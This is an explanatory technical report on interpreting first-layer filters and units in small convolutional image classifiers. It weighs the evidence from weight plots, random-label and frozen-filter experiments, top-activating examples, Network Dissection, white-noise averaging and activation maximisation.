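The evidence from VGG16 supports the habit of plotting only first-layer filters, but VGG16 learned from photographs, and digits have different pixel covariances. For the example network, you can calculate the patterns directly. The training set contains about 35 million patches of 5×5 pixels, and a random sample of 100,000 is ample for a 25×25 covariance table. Multiplying the table by each filter's weights and dividing by the variance of the filter's output gives 32 patterns to plot beside the weights. If a filter's two pictures look alike, the usual reading of the weights is safer. If they differ, a caption such as "light line on a dark ground" needs evidence from recorded responses.

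ReLU complicates this slightly because it discards the patches on which a unit's output is negative. Kindermans and colleagues therefore also calculated separate patterns for positive and negative outputs. This did about as well as the simple formula in all but one of VGG16's convolutional layers. It mattered more in the fully connected layers, where a single pattern missed much of the signal.

### Orderly filters from random labels

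Even a filter whose weights and pattern agree may be unrelated to the task. Guth and Ménard's ImageNet networks, described earlier, developed nearly normal components when trained on random labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) had already explained why this kind of structure appears in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*

Their result concerns principal components, along which patches or filters vary independently. They proved that if the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the starting weights favour no direction, then training on random labels produces first-layer filters whose principal components match those of the inputs. They call this alignment. It holds for any learning rate, number of classes or length of training, and the proof rests on a symmetry:

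1. Pick one component of the inputs and reverse its sign in every input. The distribution of the inputs stays the same, because a normal distribution is symmetric about each of its axes.
2. Reverse the same component in the starting weights. Their distribution stays the same too, because they favour no direction.
3. The labels have no relation to the inputs, so the reversal can't disturb one.
4. Gradient descent preserves the symmetry. Reversed inputs and reversed starting weights lead to reversed trained weights.
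5. Trained filters are therefore as likely to contain a given amount of the component as the same amount with the opposite sign, whatever their other components are. If this component were correlated with another one, the reversal would flip the sign of the correlation, so the correlation must be zero.

The filters vary independently along exactly the same directions, or components, as the inputs. In photographs, the components with the most variance are smooth, such as an even patch or a gradual change from left to right, because neighbouring pixels are similar. This alignment doesn't determine how strongly the filters vary along each direction. In simulated data, Maennel and colleagues found that as the variance of the inputs increased, this strength first rose and then fell.

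The proof doesn't cover real labels, since reversing a component could change what an image shows. But Maennel and colleagues found the same alignment in ordinary training. Their intuition is that a 3×3 patch of fur or sky is nearly independent of the label of the whole photograph.

Their main test used a network about as small as those considered here, with 256 convolutional filters followed by 64 fully connected neurons. They trained it on CIFAR-10, with real labels and with random ones, and scored how far the filters' components departed from those of the image patches. The score stayed very low throughout training in both cases, while a randomly chosen set of directions scored much higher. This comparison is necessary because untrained filters vary equally in every direction and so count as aligned with any data. It shows that the trained filters varied more in some directions than in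 others, and that this pattern matched the images.

You wouldn't notice the alignment between filters and image patches by looking at a single filter. To check for it visually, Maennel and colleagues trained 70 wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with random labels, each with 64 first-layer filters of 5×5 pixels, for a total of 4,480 filters. They drew the filters' strongest components next to the matching components of the image patches, and the two sets looked alike. But they describe the alignment as "visually non-obvious" in a random selection of the filters themselves. Each filter mixes many components in its own proportions, and the alignment concerns how these proportions vary across all the filters.

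The structure can still be useful. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then retrained it on 25,000 others. In one setup, it learned the new images faster than a network starting from scratch, even after they scaled its weights back to their original size. They attribute part of the gain to the alignment. With different starting weights and a different number of random classes, the same procedure slowed learning. The final accuracy on real labels was lower in both setups.

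Networks trained on meaningful tasks also develop orderly first layers, and the details of the task make little difference. According to Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, networks trained on natural images tend to develop first-layer filters that resemble colour blobs or Gabor filters, which are stripes that fade towards the edges. This happens whether the networks learn to classify images or learn without labels. When Yosinski and colleagues froze the first two layers of a network trained on half of the ImageNet classes and trained new layers above them for the other half, the result was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on those classes. A striped filter is a sign that training has worked, and researchers who don't find any tend to suspect a bug. But one can't tell from the stripes which task the network learned,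 let alone what it uses that filter for.

With a small classifier, you can run a direct test by training a second copy of the network on shuffled labels and plotting its first layer in the same way. If the second copy's filters look as orderly as the original's, their orderly look is no evidence that the original's filters suit the task.

### Random filters in working classifiers

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a filter because its weights look like noise. Researchers have tested whether such filters can be useful by freezing convolutional filters at their random starting values and training only the rest of the network. If such a network classifies well, random filters can support good decisions.

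According to Yosinski and colleagues, Jarrett and colleagues found in 2009 that random filters worked almost as well as learned ones when combined with rectification, pooling and a step that evens out local contrast. They tested this on a small dataset, Caltech-101, using networks with only two or three learned layers.

The finding didn't carry over easily to larger networks. In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues froze the first layers of an eight-layer ImageNet network at random values and trained the layers above. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. They were cautious about the cause because their network also differed from the one in the 2009 experiment in its layer sizes and non-linear function, and the version with three random layers failed to train at all. They also suggested that the learned filters in the 2009 experiment may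 have overfitted the small dataset, which would have made the random ones look better.

Later work showed that the effect of random filters depends heavily on what comes after them. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with all spatial filters (those covering more than one pixel) frozen at random values. Freezing lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points in ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a wide ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, but by at least 16 points in the other networks, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3.2 to 8.2 points in the first group and by 35.3 points in ResNet-18.

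The networks that performed well have 1×1 convolutions after their spatial ones. At each position, a 1×1 convolution takes a weighted sum of the activation maps' values there, without using neighbouring positions. The weights in this sum could still be trained.

### How combinations turn random filters into useful ones

Since a convolution is a weighted sum, adding up the outputs of several filters gives the same result as adding up the filters first and applying the sum once. Take two filters with two weights each, A = (0.6, 0.2) and B = (0.2, 0.4). Neither is an edge detector, because both respond most strongly to a patch that is white all over. But if a 1×1 convolution multiplies A's output by 3 and B's by −4, the combined filter is

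3 × (0.6, 0.2) − 4 × (0.2, 0.4) = (1.8, 0.6) − (0.8, 1.6) = (1, −1)

which is the edge filter from the start of the report. On a white patch, A gives 0.8 and B gives 0.6, and 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, as it should be for an edge detector. On a patch with a white left pixel and a black right one, the result is 3 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.2 = 1.

Two filters are enough here because there are only two weights to set. On a greyscale image, nine random 3×3 filters can almost always be combined to produce any 3×3 filter, and 25 random 5×5 filters any 5×5 filter. With barely enough filters, some combinations need very large multipliers that nearly cancel each other, so having many more filters helps in practice.

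To test this explanation, Gavrikov and Keuper replaced each spatial convolution in a ResNet-20 with a larger set of spatial filters followed by a learned 1×1 convolution, with no ReLU in between. In the largest version they used 128 times as many spatial filters, so the first layer combined 2,048 random filters into 16. The table gives the networks' accuracies in per cent, averaged over four training runs. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

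| Dataset | Ordinary network | Random filters, learned combinations | Learned filters, learned combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.60 | 91.89 | 91.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.84 | 61.31 | 59.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.65 | 93.65 | 93.44 |
| SVHN | 96.36 | 96.34 | 96.31 |

Gavrikov and Keuper stress that the random filters sometimes beat the learned ones, and suggest that freezing prevents overfitting. But most of the differences are close to the variation between runs, which was 0.23 points for the ordinary network on CIFAR-10. A safer reading is that learning the spatial filters brought no clear benefit when there were enough combinations. On ImageNet, with one run per configuration, a ResNet-18 variant reached 72.60 per cent accuracy with learned filters and 37.85 per cent with frozen random ones. Adding learned combinations raised the frozen version to 61.28 per cent, and with 64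 times as many filters it reached 72.46 per cent.

What a viewer would see in such a network depends on which weights are plotted. The frozen filters look like pure noise, but recognisable shapes appear in the same layer once the combinations are multiplied out. In one series of plots from Gavrikov and Keuper, a green blob emerges from noise as the number of random filters grows, first as a rough square and then as a smooth spot. The combined filters also become less random by the entropy measure described earlier. With 9×9 filters, though, they never became as sharp as learned ones, and the accuracy gap was wider for larger filters until there were enough combinations to close it.

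Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, reached a similar result by splitting each convolution into a depthwise spatial step and a 1×1 step that mixes the channels. They froze one step or the other in ResNets and in ConvMixer, a newer convolutional design, and trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Networks that learned only the channel mixing were nearly as accurate as fully trained ones, and in ResNets the gap closed as the networks got wider. Accuracy was far lower when only the spatial filters were learned. ConvMixer's learned 8×8 filters are easy to inspect and had visible structure, but random filters gave comparable accuracy.

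Some fixed filters work better than others, and the most regular-looking ones did worst. When Cazenavette and colleagues gave every channel the same nine random filters, accuracy fell sharply. Box filters, whose weights are all equal, did even worse, and filters that pass each pixel on unchanged failed badly. They think random filters succeed because each one picks up a different range of detail, from coarse to fine, so that together they cover nearly everything the later weights might use. If they are right, accuracy depends on the variety of the whole set, which you can't judge from the shape of one filter.

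Smoothing random filters removes the graininess that makes them look like noise. In one experiment, smoothing didn't change the networks' accuracy on ordinary images, but it made them much more resistant to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image calculated to cause a mistake.

The example MNIST network has no 1×1 convolutions, and it applies max-pooling and ReLU before the second layer combines the first layer's outputs, so the second layer can't rebuild an arbitrary first-layer filter exactly. Random filters may still work well in it. Gavrikov and Keuper inserted a ReLU before the 1×1 convolutions of their CIFAR-10 network and used 64 times as many filters. With its random filters frozen, the network reached 92.78 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.38 per cent when fully trained.

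You can't tell what a first-layer unit does in such a network just from whether its plot shows a clean edge or a jumble of greys. To measure how much the learned shapes matter for the layer as a whole, you can freeze its 832 parameters at their random starting values, train the remaining 104,674, and compare the accuracy with that of normally trained copies over several random starts. If the frozen copies do equally well, the classifier's accuracy isn't evidence that its filters had to look the way they do. If they do worse, learning the first layer helped, but you can't tell from this comparison which filters were responsible.

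## Finding what a filter responds to with real images and with noise

To learn which images make a unit respond, you run images through the trained network and record the unit's activations. This works in every layer, including those whose weights can't be viewed as pictures. The difficulty is choosing which recorded responses to look at.

### Activation maps and top-activating examples

A first-layer unit of the example network produces a 24×24 activation map for each digit. The value in row r and column c is the unit's response to the 5×5 patch whose top left pixel is in row r and column c of the image. If you draw the map next to the digit, you can see where the unit responds, and you can cut out the patch that produced any bright spot. As with weights, all maps of a unit should share one colour range. The map before ReLU also shows how close the unit came to responding at the positions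 that ReLU sets to zero.

Nobody wants to look at 10,000 maps, so people usually pick the images with the strongest responses, called top-activating examples:

1. Run all 10,000 test images through the network. For each one, note the largest value in the unit's activation map and its position.
2. Sort the images by this value.
3. Keep the top nine.
4. From each, cut out the area that can affect the value. In the example network, which pools over 3×3 blocks between its two convolutions, this is 5×5 pixels for a first-layer unit and 19×19 for a second-layer one.
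5. Look for what the nine crops have in common.

Using the average of the map in step 1 instead of the maximum can change the ranking. A single sharp corner gives a high maximum but a low average, while a thick stroke that excites the unit weakly along its whole length may do the reverse. A caption should therefore mention which value was used.

The crops are at least real images, so no algorithm can have added patterns to them. In experiments described later, viewers predicted responses better from natural examples than from synthetic images.

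### What nine images leave out

Nine images out of 10,000 show only the top 0.09 per cent of the ranking. They are even less informative about individual responses, because a first-layer unit produces 576 per image, or 5.76 million in all. Suppose a unit's nine best images are all 7s, with responses between 5.6 and 6.0, and the next thousand are 5s, with responses of about 5.5. Anyone who sees only the nine will call the unit a detector for 7s, but it probably responds to the horizontal bar at the top of both digits.

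The nine images also tend to resemble each other whether or not the unit is special. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ranked MNIST test images by the activations of single units and then by random directions. A direction is a weighted sum of the activations in a layer, and a single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all others. The top images for one unit were mostly 0s, 5s and 6s, which the researchers described as sharing a lower round stroke. But the top images for random directions looked just as coherent, and one row consisted almost entirely of 5s. In AlexNet, too, the top images for random directions looked as coherent as those for single units.

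Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of them. However, they judged the rows by eye, and it isn't clear what kind of network they used. They call it convolutional in one place, but their list of MNIST models has only fully connected networks and a classifier built on an autoencoder. A more modest conclusion is that coherent top images are weak evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own. Similar images produce similar activations, so the highest values of almost any weighted sum will come from a group of similar images, especially in a collection with about a thousand versions of each digit. You can check how weak the evidence is by making the same grid for ten random directions in the layer, mixing these grids with those of the real units, and seeing whether they are just as easy to caption.

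Showing the whole range of responses helps with the other problem. *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (Guo and Farrell, 2025) presents a grid of images, called a full-scale visualisation, for a large network that learns to find parts such as beaks and wheels. Each column shows images for one filter, spaced evenly from its strongest response to its weakest. The images near the top usually contained the filter's pattern, and those further down matched it less and less. Many filters responded to several patterns, and those with a low maximum activation were the least consistent.

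For a small network, you could divide the images that give a unit a non-zero response into ten equal groups, from strongest to weakest, and show nine random images from each group as one row of a grid. An eleventh row should show images that give no response, because a caption that also fits those images is wrong or incomplete.

### Testing a caption on new images

A caption is easy to defend after the fact, because people can stretch "curved stroke" to fit most digits. Writing it down as a prediction before looking at new images makes it testable. A researcher can use training images to choose the response threshold and a caption precise enough for someone else to apply, such as "responds when there is a horizontal bar in the top third of the digit". That person then sorts a few hundred test images by the caption without seeing the activations.

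Describing how well a unit detects a feature requires two numbers. The hit rate is the share of images with the feature that make the unit respond, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without the feature that make it respond. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 test images contain a closed loop, and the unit's 100 strongest responses all come from them. The precision, or share of responses that come from images with a loop, is then 100 per cent. But a threshold that admits only those 100 images misses the other 900 with a loop, so the hit rate is 10 per cent. If you lower the threshold until the unit responds to 900 of the images with a loop, it may also respond to 2,700 of the 9,000 without one. The false-alarm rate is then 30 per cent, and three out of four responses come from images with no loop.

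Large networks have units like this. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on AlexNet and found that precision gave misleadingly high estimates, as did a measure based on a unit's average activation for a class. That average can be high even if the unit responds to very few images of the class. The most selective units had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both. So did units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that others had described as object detectors.

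On MNIST, a caption can also pass the test for the wrong reason. Nearly every 0, 6, 8 and 9 has a loop, so "responds to loops" and "responds to those four digits" make almost the same predictions. To tell them apart, you need images on which the predictions differ, such as a 2 with a loop at the bottom left or a 4 that closes at the top.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units have no single caption because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call them polysemantic. One explanation is that the layer has more features to represent than it has units, so it spreads some of them over several units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions for this reason, and the idea is easy to work through with two units and three features:

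| Feature in the image | Unit A | Unit B | A + B − 1, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hook | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Loop | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Unit A responds to bars and loops. Its nine top images will probably show only bars, because loops give a weaker response, and you would find the loops only by sampling images further down the ranking. No unit responds only to loops, but a unit in the next layer can isolate them by adding A and B with a bias of −1. This works only if bars and hooks seldom occur in the same image, because together they give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is more than a real loop gives.

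Looking at directions instead of units doesn't always solve the problem. In the example, A + B is higher for a loop than for any other single feature, but it also gives 1 for a bar. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes the general point that if a layer has more features than independent directions, some feature directions must respond to several things. Networks need a non-linear step, such as the ReLU above, to suppress this interference.

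Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested whether combinations of units are easier to interpret than single units. They used an early layer of 256 units in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, and averaged each unit's activation map to get one number per unit for each image. They then used K-means to group images with similar activations, and treated the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each unit or direction by how similar its top five images were, as measured by another convolutional network. In early layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this measure agreed moderately well with people's choices in an earlier experiment, with a score that reached 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

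The directions scored higher than the units, both when the test used images from the top of the activation range and when it used images from the middle. Most of the possible pairs of units, when added together, scored lower than the better unit of the pair. A fair number did improve, but units that were already easy to interpret had the least to gain.

There are two reasons not to conclude that the network had learned the combinations as features. First, k-means groups images with similar activations, so the top images of a group centre can be expected to resemble each other, whereas a single unit's top images need only share one high value. Second, Klindt and colleagues found the same gap between directions and units in an untrained network. Training did change what the images had in common. The best predictor of whether an image would excite a direction was colour before training and the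 class label afterwards.

Researchers have continued the search for better directions with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the CIFAR-10 test, a sparse autoencoder scored higher than single units but lower than K-means. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts any single number computed from the input as a unit, whether it comes from a neuron, a convolutional channel, a combination of neurons or a sparse autoencoder. A caption for a combination therefore needs the same hit rates and false-alarm rates as a caption for a filter.

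### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Captions also depend on who writes them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer with a collection of labelled photographs called Broden. In most of them, people had outlined each object, part or material, and every pixel also had a colour name. The method tests each unit against 1,197 concepts:

1. Record the unit's activation maps for all images, and find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the values exceed.
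2. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept (the intersection), and those that are marked, labelled or both (the union). Add up each count over the images.
4. Divide the total intersection by the total union. The result, called IoU, is 0 if the areas never overlap and 1 if they match exactly.
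5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

The bar for counting a unit as a detector is low. If a concept covers 1,000 pixels, the unit marks 500, and 100 of these overlap, the IoU is 100/1,400, or 0.07. The unit passes although 80 per cent of its marked area lies outside the concept and 90 per cent of the concept is unmarked. A higher bar would make detectors for common concepts harder to find, because a unit marks only about 0.5 per cent of all pixels. Even at the current bar, a unit that marks only pixels of a colour filling 15 per cent of the total fails, with an IoU of 0.5/15, or 0.03. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

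Human raters then checked whether the labels fitted. For each tested unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, they saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only units whose human-written descriptions raters had already accepted.

| Convolutional layer | Units with an accepted description | Human labels accepted on retest | Network Dissection labels accepted |
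|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

(Guo and Farrell cite the 71 per cent as the share of AlexNet's filters that are interpretable, but it is the share of labels that raters accepted for units already judged interpretable.)

The method did worst in the first layer, which most resembles the layers of a small classifier. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden's vocabulary, which has few terms for simple patterns besides colours and textures. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, reports that raters accepted only 26 per cent of the texture labels in that layer. The vocabulary can also distort labels in higher layers. For example, the method labelled one fourth-layer unit "crosswalk" where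 a person had written "horizontal lines".

Broden's photographs are of no use for a digit classifier, but you can write a program to label a small vocabulary of concepts. It can find strokes of each orientation from changes in brightness, closed loops by filling in the background from the edge of the image, and line ends by thinning the strokes. The five steps then work as before, with a threshold suited to how common the concepts are.

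### Random weights and rotated units

A score above 0.04 means little unless you know how often it would occur by chance. Bau and colleagues tested an AlexNet with random weights and tracked another through training. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear in its fifth layer only after about 10,000 training steps, or some 2.6 million images, so random weights don't account for them. This evidence is weaker for first layers, because a random filter applied to a colour photograph weights red, green and blue unequally and so favours some colour anyway. For a small network, it helps to run the same scoring on an untrained copy and report both counts.

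Their other control tests whether single units are special. Suppose you replace units A and B with two mixtures, P = 0.8A + 0.6B and Q = 0.8B − 0.6A. This replacement is a rotation. It loses no information, since 0.8P − 0.6Q gives back A, and a later layer can undo it. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer and found that the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Partial rotations produced smaller drops.

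The rotation caused this drop without making the network much less capable. In the longer account, the researchers froze an AlexNet up to the fifth layer and retrained the layers above it, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones. Ten more random rotations of two AlexNets, one trained on places and the other on ImageNet, also reduced the number of concepts. In another experiment, batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors even though it raised accuracy slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent.

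A case in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* explains the apparent contradiction between this result and the one from Szegedy and colleagues. Under one random rotation, the top images for the best head direction looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Someone who saw only the top images would have missed this difference. The K-means result is also compatible with this one, because an algorithm searched for those directions, whereas a random rotation picks them at random.

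Single units are thus better to examine than random mixtures of units, at least in AlexNet, but a unit without a label may still contribute to a feature that several units share. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) acknowledges that its method relies on interpretable units emerging during training. The method can count those units, but a low count isn't evidence that a layer has learned nothing.

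### Averaging noise

Testing a unit on real images only shows how it responds to patterns that are in the dataset. Neuroscientists studying cells in the eye and brain avoid this limit by using white noise, in which every pixel is random and independent of the others. They show a cell many noise images and average them, giving more weight to images that cause a stronger response. Random details cancel out, and whatever tends to excite the cell remains.

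In a first layer, this average gives you nothing new. Let x be a patch of noise whose pixels are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ². The unit's response is y = max(0, w·x + b), where w is its weights, b is its bias, and w·x is the weighted sum of the pixels.

1. Let u be w divided by its length |w|. Write the patch as x = s u + r, where s measures how much of u the patch contains, and r is the remainder, at right angles to u.
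2. Then w·x = |w| s. The response depends on s alone, whatever r is.
3. In normally distributed white noise, s and r are independent, and r averages zero.
4. The average of y times r is therefore the average of y times zero, which is zero. Only the part along u survives.
5. The average of y times s is positive for any unit that ever responds, because y is larger when s is larger.

With E[ ] for an average over all patches, the response-weighted average is

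E[y x] / E[y] = (E[y s] / E[y]) × w / |w|

This is a positive number times the weights. When the bias is zero, the number in brackets is about 1.25σ, however large the weights are. The average is then as strong for a near-zero filter as for a strong one, so it contains less information than a plot of the weights.

The type of noise affects whether the weighted average is proportional to the filter's weights. Suppose a filter has weights (2, 1) and a bias of 0, and each pixel is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The responses to (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the weighted average is (4, 2)/4 = (1, 0.5), which is proportional to the weights. With a bias of −2, the filter responds only to (1, 1), so the average is (1, 1) and the two weights look equal. Normally distributed noise gives the right proportions for any bias because it is spherically symmetric, meaning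 that no direction is more likely than another. If the noise has a nonzero mean, you have to subtract it first.

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried this on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that the averages for first-layer units exactly matched the learned filters. The derivation predicts this match, so the result shows that their procedure works but adds no information beyond the weights.

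Deeper in a network, the average shows a unit as a picture made of pixels, which the unit's weights can't provide. In Borji and Lin's MNIST network, which pools over 2×2 blocks rather than 3×3, the picture for a second-layer unit covers only 14×14 pixels. But the average can also miss what a unit detects. The unit described earlier in the report, which adds the outputs of two opposite edge filters after ReLU, responds equally to any patch and its negative, so the two cancel and the average is blank. Spike-triggered covariance can recover the edge because it measures how much the patches that excite the unit vary, rather than their average. For this unit, the response-weighted variance along the edge direction is twice the ordinary variance of the noise, and in every other direction it is unchanged. Borji and Lin describe the technique but leave it to future work.

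### Classification images

The same idea works for a whole classifier. You feed it noise images, group them by the class it assigns, and average each group. Each average is called a classification image. Psychologists introduced the technique in the 1990s to study human vision.

Borji and Lin tested an MNIST network similar to the example network in this report. It has two convolutional layers, with 20 and 50 filters of 5×5 pixels, each followed by pooling, and it classified 99.2 per cent of the test digits correctly. They gave it one million white-noise images and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. They were surprised that the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. These averages began to take shape after about 10,000 images. When they fed the averages back in, the network classified all of them correctly except the one for 8, which it classified as a 2. A purely linear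 classifier couldn't make this mistake, because an average of images from one of its classes always stays in that class.

The network classified most of the noise as 8. Borji and Lin suggest that this is because an 8 has much in common with the other digits. They may be right, but the classifier has to assign every noise image to one of ten digits, and its choice could depend on the biases or on chance in training. Retraining from several random starts would show whether 8 is always the most common label.

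Uneven piles also affect how the pictures look. Averaging a pile of n images reduces the noise in each pixel to 1/√n of that in a single image. In a Fashion-MNIST experiment with a more structured kind of noise, 484,047 of the million images were classified as bags and only three as sandals. The average for bags has almost no noise left, while the average for sandals still has 58 per cent of the noise in a single image. When a model has many classes, some piles may be empty. When Borji and Lin gave a million noise images to a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, 564 of the 1,000 classes received none. Published averages should each be labelled with n.

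On CIFAR-10, one million colour noise images gave averages that looked nothing like the classes. Borji and Lin think this may be because digits and clothes are centred and aligned, whereas photographed animals and vehicles appear in many different positions.

### Readable and useful averages

Borji and Lin also measured how much information the averages contain. They used the ten averages as templates, multiplying each one by a test digit pixel by pixel, adding up the products, and choosing the class with the highest total. The last column of the table gives the percentage of MNIST test digits that this method classified correctly, where chance is 10 per cent.

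| Template for each digit | Looks like digits? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Noise average, convolutional network | yes, for 0 to 7 | 25.8% |
| Noise average, logistic regression | no | 47.6% |
| Average training digit | yes | 63.1% |
| Weights of logistic regression | not reported | 83.8% |

The readable averages from the convolutional network did much worse at classifying images than the unreadable ones from logistic regression, although the network is the better classifier (99.2 per cent against 92.46). On CIFAR-10, the unreadable averages correctly classified 23.71 per cent of the test images, nearly as many as the readable ones did on MNIST. So you can't tell from how an average looks how well it separates the classes.

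The argument used for first-layer units also helps explain the results for logistic regression. The model computes ten weighted sums of the pixels, so any part of the noise at right angles to all ten sets of weights has no effect on its answer. If the noise is spherically symmetric, that part averages to zero, and the averages are mixtures of the model's weights. As shown earlier, these weights may be large on pixels that serve only to cancel something, so the averages can look like a jumble and still be good templates. The convolutional network has no single template for each digit, so its averages can only approximate how it responds to noise, which does not resemble the digits it has to classify.

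The averages can also help locate a planted patch that a network has learned to rely on. Borji and Lin put a small x-shaped patch in the top left corner of half the 0s in the MNIST training set and relabelled those images as 1s. The trained network did nearly perfectly on clean digits but classified every patched 0 as a 1. Its classification images showed strong activity in that corner. The method also located planted patches when 8s were relabelled as 9s and when CIFAR-10 birds were relabelled as cats. These are the study's most convincing results, because the researchers knew where the patches were and the findings didn't depend on an average resembling anything.

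Noise with some structure built in gave clearer pictures but weaker evidence. In one test the noise was generated from the principal components of the training images, and in another it came from briefly trained autoencoders whose outputs contained faint digits. The averages looked more like the classes, and with the autoencoders about 100 images were enough. But if the noise already contains faint 3s, any classifier that can pick them out will produce an average that looks like a 3, however it works inside.

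### Whether readable averages imply human-like vision

Borji and Lin suggest more broadly that convolutional networks may extract features in the same way as human vision. Their reason is that the convolutional network's MNIST averages make sense to people, while those of logistic regression and two other kinds of network don't.

Their CIFAR-10 results make this doubtful, because those averages also came from a convolutional network and were unreadable. If the alignment of the images explains the difference, as Borji and Lin propose, readability depends at least partly on the dataset, and a readable average is poor evidence about mechanisms. Training the same network on digits placed at random positions on a larger canvas would test this explanation. If the averages become unreadable while accuracy stays high, alignment was responsible.

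The architecture may also make the averages smoother, and smooth shapes are easier to recognise whatever produced them. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, and pooling reduces the effect of small shifts, so neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects. Logistic regression has a separate weight for every pixel and nothing that keeps neighbouring weights similar. *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled* raises a similar concern about comparisons with the visual cortex, since a network's responses depend on its architecture as well as its training.

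The comparison also lacks data from people. A person can recognise a 3 in the network's average, but the person's own average might not look like it. To find out, you would have to ask people to sort the same kind of noise into digits, average the images in each pile, and check whether the results are closer to the convolutional network's or to logistic regression's.

Borji and Lin draw another parallel with people. When they gradually mixed a digit into noise, the network's accuracy rose along an S-shaped curve like those psychologists measure in human subjects. But almost any good classifier would produce a similar curve, because its accuracy has to rise from near zero to near 100 per cent as the digit emerges.

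## Synthesising an image that excites a filter

Activation maximisation searches for a pattern that excites a unit, whereas real images and noise show the unit's response only to patterns they already contain. A program starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's response. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method, which later work usually calls feature visualisation. The results look more like finished pictures than plots of weights do, but they depend more on the program's settings.

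### The algorithm

Training changes the weights while the images stay the same. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image:

1. Choose the objective, which is the number to raise, such as a unit's response at one position.
2. Choose a starting image. Erhan and colleagues set each pixel to a random value between 0 and 1.
3. Shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random (optional).
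4. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel how fast the objective rises as that pixel gets brighter.
5. Multiply the gradient by a small step size and add it to the image.
6. Make the image a little more regular, for example by blurring it (optional).
7. Repeat from step 3.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, write steps 4 to 6 as

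x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here x is the image, a is the activation, η is the step size, and r is the regulariser, an operation that makes the image more regular. Subtracting a penalty from the objective has much the same effect. The method has changed little since. For example, *SALVE* (2025) combines two such penalties with random transformations.

Maximising the unit's output after ReLU can fail if that output is zero for the starting image. Small changes to the pixels usually leave it at zero, so the gradient is zero and the image never changes. Erhan and colleagues maximise the weighted sum plus the bias, before any non-linear step, which avoids the problem.

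For a convolutional unit, you can maximise the response at one position or over the whole activation map. If you maximise it at one position, only the pixels in that position's receptive field change (5×5 or 19×19 in the example network), and the rest of the image keeps its starting noise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses whole maps for most of its pictures of GoogLeNet, the ImageNet network also called InceptionV1.

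Maximising the sum of a whole feature map can fail in a first layer. If you add up the map of the edge filter (−1, 0, 1) before ReLU, the filter multiplies every pixel away from the border by −1 as often as by 1, so the contributions cancel and the program changes only the columns at the left and right borders. Adding up the map after ReLU prevents this. Starting from a noisy image makes some positions in the map positive, so the gradient isn't zero.

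To synthesise an image for one of the ten output neurons, you can maximise either the digit's score or its probability, which depends on all ten scores. If two classes both have a score of 3 and the other eight scores are much lower, each of the two has a probability of about 50 per cent. Lowering the second score to −1 raises the first class's probability to about 98 per cent, although its own score is still 3. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising scores. The standard explanation, they note, is that an image can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other scores, but they think that probabilities may simply be harder to optimise.

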